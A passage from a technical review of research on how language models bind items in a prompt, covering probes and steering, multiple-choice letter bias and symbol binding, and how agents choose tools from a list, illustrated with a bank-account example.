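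Two other studies got much worse results from steering. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 short patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 45% of the hazards in its written replies. The best steering method corrected 24% of the missed hazards and broke 6% of the correct detections. Changing sparse autoencoder features had no effect on any answer. In a second model, built around medical concepts that researchers can adjust, changing the relevant concepts corrected 20% of the misses but broke 53% of the correct detections, and changing random concepts did about as well.

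Basu and colleagues overstate the gap between what the model represents and what it does, which they put at 53 points. They subtract the share of hazards the model flagged from an AUROC, which is a different kind of measure. Their keyword search also missed many warnings in the replies. With a better one, the share of flagged hazards rose from 45% to 73%. The steering results are harder to dismiss, because they scored replies the same way before and after the edits.

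Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models on trivia questions. They found the direction that best separated correct answers from invented ones, but steering along it at six strengths corrected no errors. They suggest that the direction may correlate with errors without causing them, or that they may have steered in the wrong place or at the wrong strength.

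Ravulapalli and colleagues reply that the tasks, the layers and the kind of direction were all different, so neither result applies to theirs. They add that their own result may not apply to those tasks, which they didn't run. Their point about the kind of direction is convincing, because a single direction for "correct" contains no information about which answer is correct and so cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. The binding repair chooses a specific task for each prompt. The negative results are good evidence against a general-purpose truth control, but they are barely relevant to whether models hold pairings from the prompt.

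However, when Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other small models, using a fixed layer instead of choosing one for each model, the repair corrected at most 19% of the errors. Even supplying the right answer corrected only 13% to 38%, so editing that layer had little effect on these models' answers, however good the probe was.

### Restating the pairing

A simpler remedy is to repeat the pairing in the prompt. Karim and colleagues inserted the correct pairing every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler, so a copy was always near the question. In the first task at 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. In the second task, it went from 0% to 76%.

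This shows that the models could do the task when the information was close by, but not that they still held the distant copy. Karim and colleagues designed two useful controls, one restating something irrelevant in the same format and the other restating the wrong value, but they report no results from either.

Restating doesn't always work. In the second task at 2,048 tokens, it improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attributed this to the model no longer giving any of the candidate words, but that can't be the whole explanation. The average value margin was still negative, at −1.35, so a wrong candidate usually outscored the right one as well. The gains were also uneven in a more natural task based on notes. At 2,048 tokens, restating raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43% to 60% and Gemma-2-9b-it from 82% to 100%.

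In these tests the researchers already knew the right pairing. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried a version that doesn't require this knowledge. They used a probe to read the pairing from the model's own vectors, then wrote it into the prompt just before the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.5 points across six models. Restating a wrong pairing in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by an average of 9.6 points, so the improvement came from the content and not the format. Accuracy fell from 94% to 89% for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the one model that was already near its ceiling.

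DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's rise from 28% to 69% is larger than the main experiment would predict. In that experiment, the probe was right on only 14% of the model's errors, which would allow a rise of about 10 points. The probe may have worked much better in the second experiment, but the researchers didn't keep the trial-by-trial records needed to check.

The safest approach for the bank is to take Ann's account number from the customer database and restate it immediately before the request. This requires the software to look up the right Ann, and restating the wrong number would make the accident more likely.

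### How often a wrong answer hides the right pairing

The probe's accuracy on errors isn't itself the share of errors in which the model held the right pairing, because some correct readings are lucky guesses. Suppose the probe reads every held pairing correctly and otherwise guesses among the eight tasks. If $s$ is the share of errors with a held pairing, its accuracy will be

$$p = s + \frac{1-s}{8}$$

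The median accuracy of 29% then gives a share of about 19% of errors. The share is highest for OPT-1.3B, at 60%. The true shares could be higher, since a linear probe may miss pairings that the model holds in another form.

The answer also depends on the test. When Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated their experiment on eight more models, with four pairs and no filler, the probe was right on 47% to 80% of the errors. The same calculation, with a baseline of one in four, gives shares of 30% to 73%. Results for Pythia-1.4B vary even more widely:

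| Test of Pythia-1.4B | Expected from guessing | Probe accuracy on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs (Ravulapalli and colleagues) | 13% | 64% |
| Six pairs (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | 17% | 83% |
| Six pairs, with newly written code (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | 17% | 95% |
| Six pairs, last layer only, new wording in the test (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | 17% | 14% |

The last row shows that such a probe's advantage may not hold in practice. The advantage vanished in a test that changed the wording of the prompts between training and testing and read only the last layer. The test doesn't show which change was responsible.

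Pairings that change partway through a text are harder for a probe to find. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried prompts in which a later instruction replaces an earlier pairing, and others in which a pairing applies only within a stated part of the text. When the model answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B fell to 31% and 28%, close to its baseline. Explaining the replacement rule in the prompt didn't help the model. Similarly, when objects moved between boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe read a box's original contents 54% to 87% of the time, but its current contents at most 29%. If Ann's account number has changed, such a probe may well find the old one.

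There is little evidence about stronger models. Ravulapalli and Chadha report a probe accuracy of 73% on the errors of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but they didn't release the code that produced the figure. The most accurate model in the main test, Qwen2.5-14B, was right 97.9% of the time. It made about four errors in each set of 200 prompts, below the researchers' minimum of 30, so they report no probe result for it.

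Ravulapalli and colleagues found that, among the 14 models they could measure, the more accurate ones tended to still hold the right pairing more often when they made an error. They suggest that this trend may continue in the best models. The repair experiment is weak evidence for the same trend. With longer filler, Qwen2.5-14B made more mistakes, and steering towards the probe's reading corrected 52% of them, compared with 18% for a random push.

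## Answer letters in multiple-choice questions

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right answer and then write the letter attached to it. Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and lists Sydney as option B and Canberra as option C. A model that writes B may have selected Sydney, or it may have selected Canberra and written the wrong letter, which would be an output-mapping error. Most tests score both mistakes the same way.

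Early multiple-choice tests of language models usually didn't label the options with letters. As Robinson, Rytting and Wingate explained in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), researchers showed the model only the question and took the answer to whose text the model assigned the highest probability. This method can penalise a right answer for unusual wording, and the model never sees the options side by side. Listing the options with letters solves both problems, but only if the model can match each letter to its text, an ability Robinson and colleagues named *symbol binding*. GPT-3 had trouble with it. For one question, it chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and still chose A when the order was reversed, which changed its answer from pizza to French beans.

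One way to measure symbol binding is to ask each question with the options in every possible order. The agreement score is the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer. Suppose the question asks for Australia's capital and the options are Canberra, Sydney and Perth, which can be arranged in six orders. A model that picks Canberra in four orders and Sydney in two scores 4/6, or 67%. A model that always answers A picks each city twice and scores 33%, the lowest possible score. The score ignores correctness, so a model that always picks Sydney gets 100% despite being wrong every time.

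With four options, the lowest possible score is 25%. On a sample of science questions, GPT-2 scored close to that, GPT-3 did better, and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. The difference affected how much the models seemed to know. On the full set of questions, GPT-3 answered 57% correctly with the best of the older methods and 41% with letters, while Codex answered 66% correctly with the best of the older methods and 83% with letters.

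### Heads that promote the letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for the parts of a model that produce the answer letter. The study used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give a letter and 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts, so it contained a little information that it could not express as a letter. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% with letters and 65% with answer texts.

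In the large model, some attention heads at the last token, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Other heads bring information from the right answer's text to the last token, and the correct letter heads use it to find the letter. The model needs an indirect route like this because each letter comes before its text, and a token can't attend to later ones. The correct letter heads seem to find the letter partly by the option's place in the list, which is similar to the ordering IDs found in other binding tasks. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this account explained only a third to a half of the heads' effect.

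Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, designed a task that requires little except symbol binding. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested could write "yellow" when there were no options, so any mistake with the letters must come from the multiple-choice format. Many of the models were perfect or nearly perfect on this task but did much worse on MMLU, which suggests that most of their MMLU errors came from the difficulty of the questions rather than from symbol binding. The ability appeared quite suddenly during the training of Olmo 7B, an open model, whose score on the colour task rose from near chance to nearly 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

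Wiegreffe and colleagues also found signs that the model picks a place in the list before a letter. In the version of Olmo trained to follow instructions, patching showed that a single attention head in layer 24 largely determined which option the model chose. When the options had the letters Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right letter only at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the option's place and layer 29 its symbol.

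### Choosing first and labelling later

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested this two-stage account directly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 school science questions and a version of the colour task with "this object" in place of "corn", so that the models could not answer from memory.

Linear probes were trained to predict which of the four options was correct from the vectors at several tokens after the list. At the line break right after the last option, which comes before the word "Answer", the probe worked well in the middle layers. At the tokens just before the letter, it worked well only in late layers.

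These results alone do not show whether the probes detected an option's place or its letter, because in an ordinary prompt the third option is always C. Wong and colleagues therefore reassigned the letters at random and left the texts in their original order, so the third option might now be labelled A. For that option, the same probe should still give "third" if the vector encodes the place, but "A" if it encodes the letter. At the line break after the list, the probe still identified the place, but it did not identify the new letter in any layer. Just before the answer, it identified the new letter but not the place in the late layers. The models seem to select a place in the list and convert it into a letter later, just as Llama-3-70B selected "second drink" before it retrieved "coffee" in Prakash and colleagues' stories.

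Patching gave more direct evidence. At the line break after each option, the researchers had found a direction in the vector that marks whether that option is right. They took a prompt in which, for example, A was Canberra and B was Sydney, and made a second prompt by swapping either the two letters or the two texts. The right answer was now B. They then copied vectors from the original run into the second run and measured how far the logit for A recovered:

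$$F = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original logit. The researchers copied either the mark alone or the whole vector, and they matched the options either by text (Canberra to Canberra) or by letter (A to A).

| What they copied | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
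|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mark, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole vector, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole vector, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Copying the mark by text did almost nothing, which is unsurprising because Canberra is marked as right in both prompts. Copying by letter moves the mark from Canberra to Sydney, and the model then shifts towards Sydney's letter. This is good evidence that the models work out which option is right and use that to find its letter.

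The score of 1.02 also implies that Canberra's vector carries information about its letter. When only the letters are swapped, Canberra has the same text and the same place in both prompts, so copying its whole vector could not otherwise restore the answer "A". The model therefore seems to pair each text with its letter as it reads the option, and to retrieve the chosen option's letter later.

The evidence that the model stores a single final choice at the end of the list is weaker. Patching the four-way probe's directions had almost no effect at the line break there and a large effect only at the last token before the letter. The model may instead go back to the marks on the individual options when it answers. Wong and colleagues did not trace wrong answers, so their experiments show a stage where an error could produce the wrong letter, but not how often that happens.

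### A preference for certain letters

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued instead that reordering changes answers because models have a *selection bias*, a preference for certain letters whatever the letters stand for. LLaMA-30B scored 53% on MMLU with the answers in their original order, 68% when every right answer was moved to A, and 41% when every right answer was moved to D. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 61% with the right answers at D to 74% with them at C.

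They describe a model's answer as the product of a preference and a belief:

$$P(d_i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\,P_{\text{belief}}(o_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is a letter and $o_i$ is the text currently paired with it. The formula always pairs them correctly, because each letter receives the full score of its own text. The model can still choose the wrong option if it is biased toward that option's letter.

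A preference for A might be a preference for whatever comes first. To test this, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. GPT-3.5's accuracy remained about as uneven across the four letters, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points instead of 5.5. When they removed the letters and asked for the answer's text, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. The letter therefore seems to have mattered more than the position in GPT-3.5, but the results varied between models. In LLaMA-2-70B, the standard deviation on MMLU rose slightly without letters.

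### Which errors each explanation predicts

Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 50%, Sydney 30%, Melbourne 15% and Perth 5%. It binds letters to options perfectly but doubles the score of whichever option is labelled A. The table shows the results as the options rotate through the four letters.

| A | B | C | D | Two highest scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra 100, Sydney 30 | Canberra |
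| Perth | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra 50, Sydney 30 | Canberra |
| Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra 50, Melbourne and Sydney 30 | Canberra |
| Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | Sydney 60, Canberra 50 | Sydney |

Selection bias causes an error only when a plausible wrong answer has the favoured letter. If the model gave Canberra a probability of 80%, it would be right in every row.

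Now suppose the model cannot bind letters to texts at all. Its beliefs about the cities no longer affect the letter, so it writes A, the letter it prefers, in all four rows. It therefore "chooses" Canberra, Perth, Melbourne and Sydney once each, including a city it considers very unlikely. Being surer of Canberra would not change its answers.

A model might also choose an option but write the letter that usually goes with its position in the list, rather than the letter printed beside it. Reassigning the letters can reveal this error, but rotating the texts can't, because the third option is still C. For example, if the list is "B. Sydney, A. Perth, D. Canberra, C. Melbourne", a model that chooses Canberra but makes this error will write C instead of D.

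| What determines the answer | Letter | City |
|---|---|---|
| The right option and its actual letter | D | Canberra |
| A preference for the letter A | A | Perth |
| A preference for the first place | B | Sydney |
| The right option and the usual letter for third place | C | Melbourne |

The last row shows an output-mapping error. A single prompt could not identify it, because a model that confused Canberra with a neighbouring option would also write A or C. Researchers would have to repeat the test with Canberra in each position. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell from 67% to 64%. Such errors may account for some of that fall, but the study did not separate them from other causes.

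In larger and newer experiments, most changed answers follow the pattern that selection bias predicts. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotated the options of 12 benchmarks for 41 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They prove that, with rotated options, a common measure of letter imbalance is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{imbalance} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

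The imbalance is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen text changes as the options rotate, and the skew is the imbalance on those questions alone. Two models can behave quite differently and still have the same imbalance. For example, a model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 has the same imbalance as one with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.2.

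The flip rate was much lower in more accurate models (a rank correlation of −0.95), and within a model the flips came mainly from questions on which the top two options had similar probabilities. The changed answers tended to move towards letters that the model favoured on a separate sample of questions. These results fit a model that binds well but is influenced by the letter when it is uncertain of the answer. They do not rule out weak binding, because Ok and colleagues measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the letters. A model that was certain of Canberra but uncertain of its letter would also spread its probability over several letters. The colour task separates these two explanations better because the model is not uncertain of the answer.

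### Correcting the letters or training the pairing

If the problem is a preference for certain letters, correcting the output may be enough. Zheng and colleagues estimate the preference by rotating the options on about 5% of the questions, then divide it out of the model's probabilities on the rest. In Ok and colleagues' tests, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the right answer from 16.7 points to 9.6, but it did not lower the flip rate. Another method is to ask each question with the options in the given order and in reverse, then multiply the two probabilities for each option's text. This reduced the gap to 8.2 points and made answers change less often. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

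Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, tried to train the pairing itself. They argue that a model which knows the right text but writes its favourite letter is failing to connect the two. Their method trains the model to write the right letter together with its text, and also shows it wrong texts paired with randomly chosen letters. For these wrong examples, the penalty is

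$$L = \max\!\left(0,\ \overline{\log P} - \log\lambda\right)$$

where $\overline{\log P}$ is the average log-probability of the example's tokens. The model pays a penalty only while it finds the wrong example more probable than a threshold set by $\lambda$.

Bias here is the average change in accuracy when all the right answers move to one letter. On MMLU, training on letters alone left a bias of 7.7 points in LLaMA2-7B and 3.8 in LLaMA2-13B. The method reduced these to 2.7 and 3.0. Adding the text to the training target without wrong examples reduced the bias to 4.7 in the smaller model but raised it to 5.6 in the larger one.

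These results are weaker evidence that binding was the cause. Xue and colleagues measure binding by the agreement score, but a preference for A lowers that score even when binding is perfect, so the score would tend to rise whenever bias falls. In LLaMA2-7B, it rose only from 78.9% to 80.8% while the bias fell by nearly two-thirds. The wrong examples also teach the model which texts are wrong, not just which letter goes with which text. The method clearly reduced letter effects in these two models, but it may have done so partly in ways other than improving binding.

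### How large the effects are now

The figures for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA no longer describe current systems. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on models from 2025 and 2026, without extended reasoning, by moving all the right answers to one letter. The table gives the difference in MMLU accuracy between the best and worst letters, in percentage points.

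| Model | Answers directly | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-32B when answering directly. The gap also depends heavily on the prompt. With five example questions and answers before each question, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B grew to 56.9 points. When told to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no effect in its extended reasoning mode. Reasoning may help because the model becomes surer of the answer, or because it writes the answer's text just before the letter.

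Some of the remaining changes are not due to order. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 1,700 difficult questions with the options in eight different orders, and also asked each question eight times in the same order. When the order stayed the same, GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer all eight times on only 82% of questions. Across the six models, which also included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of questions with a changed answer was 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition alone. GPT-6.1-sol was right in all eight orders on 98.4% of the questions that every model had got right at first. Each option kept its identifier when it moved, so the study did not test whether the models would cope with reassigned letters.

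Song and colleagues also tested Jev, which assigns probabilities directly to the options instead of writing an answer. Reordering the options raised its share of changed answers by about 26 percentage points, so a model can evidently be sensitive to order even when it doesn't write an answer.

High scores can hide what bias remains. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that shuffling the options of a law school entrance test made no significant difference to the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5 was right on 98.8% of the questions in the larger of the two test sets, so it had little room to change. Every question on which a model changes its answer must produce at least one wrong answer, so with $K$ options and an average accuracy $A$ over all $K$ rotations,

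$$\text{flip rate} \le K(1-A)$$

If a model answers five-option questions with 98.8% accuracy, its flip rate cannot exceed 6%, however strong its bias toward a letter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports a similar limit in a study by Tamba, who could detect position bias only where model accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

Questions without a right answer avoid this ceiling. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose between policies in imagined crises, with the options in random order. On arms-control questions with two options, GPT chose the second 62% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 50%. In another set of two-option questions, all three models chose the first and second options almost equally often. Where a model preferred one position, that preference probably decided between options it found about equally good, and it could also affect an agent's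 choice between two similar tools.

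## Choosing a tool from a list

Before an agent can act on Ann's account, it has to choose a tool. A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can ask to run, such as a search or a payment. The developer lists the tools in the prompt and gives each one a name, the inputs it needs and a short description. The bank's list might contain these:

```
freeze_account(account): Block all payments for now. The account stays open.
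close_account(account): End the account for good.
get_balance(account): Return the current balance.
```

If a clerk asks the agent to stop payments on Ann's account while she looks for her card, the model should write `freeze_account(account="4417")`. The bank's software then runs the function named in that text.

A tool's name works like the letter in a multiple-choice question. The model must find the description that fits the request, then write the name that goes with it. If it selects the right description, "Block all payments for now", but writes `close_account`, it has made an output-mapping error. If it selects the wrong description, it has made a retrieval error. Unlike answer letters, tool names usually mean something, so a model can also match the request directly to a name. Researchers could test whether a model relies on the names or the descriptions by swapping two tools' names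 and leaving their descriptions unchanged, much as they reassign the letters in multiple-choice tests.

### Attention to the right description

Agents can have long lists of tools to choose from. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) argues that overlooking the right tool does not explain why models choose the wrong one. Chen gave three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters 300 tasks each from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. Each task lists several tools, only one of which suits the request. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 cases.

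For each failure, Chen added up the attention from the prompt's last token to each tool's definition. The correct tool received the most attention in 80% of the failures, compared with 21% expected by chance. The wrongly chosen tool received more attention than the correct one in only 10%. Chen concludes that the model attends to the right tool but fails at a later step, the "readout", which turns the internal state into a choice.

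To support this, Chen compared several repairs on the same tasks. Two changed the prompt, by moving the right tool to the top of the list or by including it twice. Others changed the model's internal processing. The main one raises the attention to the right tool's definition by adding a constant δ to the match between query and key:

$$\alpha_{t\to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\delta\right)$$

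With δ = 8, this multiplies the definition's weight by nearly 3,000 before the weights are scaled to sum to one.

| Repair | Failures corrected | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| Boost attention to the right tool's definition | 91% | 3% |
| Steer the residual stream towards the right tool | 91% | 2% |
| Raise the logits of the right tool's name | 59% | 0% |
| Boost attention to the description but not the name | 44% | 39% |
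| Move the right tool to the top of the list | 18% | 5% |
| Include the right tool twice | 17% | 4% |

The changes to the prompt helped little. Overall accuracy stayed at 78% when the correct tool was moved to the top of the list, because the move introduced about as many errors as it corrected. A preference for the first tool in the list, which selection bias can produce, therefore explains few of these failures.

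The 91% is much weaker evidence that the models already had the right answer, because Chen supplied that answer to the method in every repair. In a separate set of artificial tasks, boosting a wrong tool's definition made the models choose wrongly almost every time, so the boost can apparently push a model towards any tool on the list. Steering had the same problem in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, where it worked even in a model that showed little sign of holding the right pairing.

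The boosted text also included the tool's name, so the model may simply have copied it. When Chen left the name out, the boost still corrected 44% of the failures, more than random choices would in lists of about five tools. But it also made so many correct choices wrong that overall accuracy fell from 78% to 57%.

Chen also points out that the attention boost and the steering corrected largely the same failures. Of those that at least one of them corrected, both corrected 87%. This sounds like good evidence that both act on a single bottleneck, but two unrelated repairs with such high success rates would overlap nearly as much. If each corrects a share $p$ of the failures at random, the expected overlap is

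$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}=\frac{0.91}{1.09}\approx 0.83$$

The 80% figure does not depend on giving the method the correct answer, so it is the better evidence. It shows that the models did not usually ignore the right tool. But attention to a description may show only that it resembles the request. Chance, at 21%, is a weak baseline because a program that compared the wording of the request with each description would also beat it. The measure also favours long definitions because it sums attention over all their tokens.

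Even if the attention retrieves information about the right tool, the wrong tool may contribute more to the model's choice, as in Smolensky's A + 1.2B. Chen's experiments do not distinguish such a retrieval error from an output-mapping error.

### Failures under forced scoring

Another problem with the 198 failures is that Chen scored the tool names instead of letting the models write their choices freely. Chen forced each tool's name into the output in turn, calculated the average log-probability of its tokens, and counted the name with the highest average as the model's choice. When the same models wrote freely on these tasks, they named the right tool 93% of the time, which leaves about 64 wrong names in 900 tasks. So at least two-thirds of the 198 failures must have come from tasks on which the model would have written the right name.

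An average can reverse a model's preference when names differ in length. Suppose the right name has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 1. A wrong name has six tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.3 and the rest 1. The averages are

$$\frac{\ln 0.6}{2}\approx -0.26 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln 0.3}{6}\approx -0.20$$

The wrong name gets the better score, although the model is twice as likely to write the right one. Some of the failures may have happened this way. In those cases, the model would normally have written the name it attended to, but the score did not reflect that.

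When the model wrote freely, the attention boost that had worked best in the forced test reduced the share of right names from 93% to 20%. A much weaker boost (δ = 2) corrected 67% of the wrong names but made 4% of the right ones wrong, which raised the share only to about 94%. A call also needs the right inputs, and with the weaker boost, the share of calls in which both the name and the inputs were right fell from 63% to 59%.

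### A selector that is not told the answer

A practical repair has to work when the right tool is unknown. Chen built one from the same attention measurements. From the three tools with the highest forced scores, it picks the one whose definition receives the most attention. To limit the harm from wrong overrides, it replaces the model's choice only when the two highest scores are close.

On BFCL, this raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%. It corrected 128 choices and made 21 correct ones wrong. On a second benchmark, Seal-Tools, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 90.7%. All three models improved on both benchmarks. These gains are better evidence than the boost was that attention contains useful information about the right tool, because this time nobody supplied the answer.

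The selector still did worse than letting the models write freely, which produced the right name 93% of the time on BFCL and 92% on Seal-Tools. Forcing a name into the output also disrupted the rest of the call. When Chen scored whole calls, including their inputs, the pipeline did 19 points worse than free writing on BFCL. Chen then added the selector's recommendation to the prompt as a hint and let the models write the call themselves. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

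The selector also failed on tasks with several steps. Chen tested it on airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers and uses tools to read and change a database. The selector lowered accuracy by 27 points, even though Chen supplied the correct earlier steps each time. The attention boost still worked when Chen specified the right tool. Attention could therefore still control the choice of tool, but measuring it just before the call was no longer a good way to identify the right one. In a real conversation, the last token may attend to a tool for many reasons, including that the agent has just used it.

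### One vector for each tool

Attention shows where a model gets information from, but the residual stream should show what it does with that information. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, a different group from the Wu and colleagues who trained a model to follow chains of variables, tried to read and change the choice there. For each tool $i$, they take two or three requests that call for it, record the vector $h_i^{(j)}$ at the last token of each prompt, and average:

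$$\bar h_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_i^{(j)}$$

They call this average the *tool vector*. To predict which tool a new request needs, they find the tool vector that points in the direction closest to the request's own vector. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add the difference between the two tool vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha(\bar h_b-\bar h_a)$$

In the bank example, they would average the vectors from a few requests to freeze accounts, do the same for a few requests to close them, and subtract the first average from the second. Adding the result during Ann's request should make the model write `close_account`.

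In the main test, eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters chose from a list of 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of tools. Steering at the last layer made the models write the target tool's full name for 56% to 78% of the pairs. Without steering, they wrote it for at most 1%, and random vectors of the same length did little better. The original abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reported 77% to 100%. In the current version, the researchers count only complete names and test the models on requests that were not used to build the tool vectors.

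Many of the remaining failures occur because models write tool names one token at a time. Four of the tools were `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`, which all start with the token "get". An edit to the last layer at the last token of the prompt can change only the first token that the model writes. If the user asked about the weather and the edit pushes towards `get_news`, the model writes "get", as it would have without the edit. It then continues from the unedited prompt and writes "weather".

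This puts a limit on the method. None of the 12 ordered pairs among the four "get" tools can work. From each of the other 11 tools, an edit can make the model start with "get", but the rest of the name will be the same whichever "get" tool was the target. At most one target in four can therefore succeed, which rules out three pairs for each of the 11 tools:

$$210-12-(11\times 3)=165$$

The three most successful models switched tools in 161 to 163 of those 165 pairs. With real tool lists and new wordings, the success rate across the eight models fell to between 31% and 53%. Tool names in real software often share a first word, so pushing a model towards the right tool may make it choose the wrong one for the same reason.

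At the last layer, steering worked no better than making the model write the target's first token. To test whether the tool vectors did more than change the output at earlier layers, Wu and colleagues compared them with directions that raise the score of the target's name. In the middle layers of three models, the tool vectors switched more calls than these directions did. The researchers then removed the part of the steering direction that directly raises the scores of tool names. After that, 92% to 100% of the switches still worked at the best middle layer, but almost none did at the last layer.

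This suggests that models partly choose a tool before they choose the tokens of its name, just as Wong and colleagues found that models choose an option before its letter. A test with meaningless names supports this. The researchers renamed 14 airline tools `act_A` to `act_N`, then gave the same names to different tools. Probes trained to identify the tool under one assignment worked about as well under the other, with accuracies of 57% to 89% in five models. The probes therefore cannot have relied on the names, but they may have relied on the conversation, which was otherwise the same under both assignments. If the tool and its name are separate, output-mapping errors are possible, but the experiments did not measure how often they happen.

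### Whether the model knew the right tool

Chen describes the attention results as further evidence that models represent the right tool but fail when they convert it into output. Chen credits Wu and colleagues and *ASA* (2026), a paper on steering tool use, with establishing this earlier, but the current version of Wu and colleagues' paper does not support that claim.

The first difficulty is that the right tool can be identified from the request alone. Wu and colleagues gave the requests to a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a single vector. Its input included neither the list of tools nor the language model's internal state. They compared each request's vector with the average vector of each tool's example requests, or with the vector of the tool's description if there were no other examples. The table gives results for BFCL, where they tested the encoder on a sample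 of 150 requests.

| Model | Writes the right tool | Tool vectors find the right tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before instruction training | 3% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after instruction training | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, after instruction training | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction training | 90% | 53% |
| Sentence encoder, request only | – | 81% |

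In the first two rows, the readout may detect only the topic of the request. A request for tomorrow's temperature in Paris is obviously about the weather, and any reasonable representation of its meaning will be close to those of other weather requests. The right tool can be identified about as often from the encoder, which has no tools to call. These rows therefore may not show that the models represent the right tool but cannot name it.

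Instruction-trained models, the kind developers would use as agents, show the opposite gap. They write the right tool more often than the readout from the tool vectors identifies it, so replacing their choices with the readout's would usually make them less accurate. When the researchers did this for the tenth of BFCL calls where the readout was least certain, accuracy fell in every model. Replacing larger shares also lowered accuracy.

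In 20 live airline tasks from τ-bench, replacing the model's choice of tool with the one the readout indicated changed the success rate by between −30 and +5 points across five models. None of the changes was statistically significant. With only 20 tasks, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but the results give no reason to expect one.

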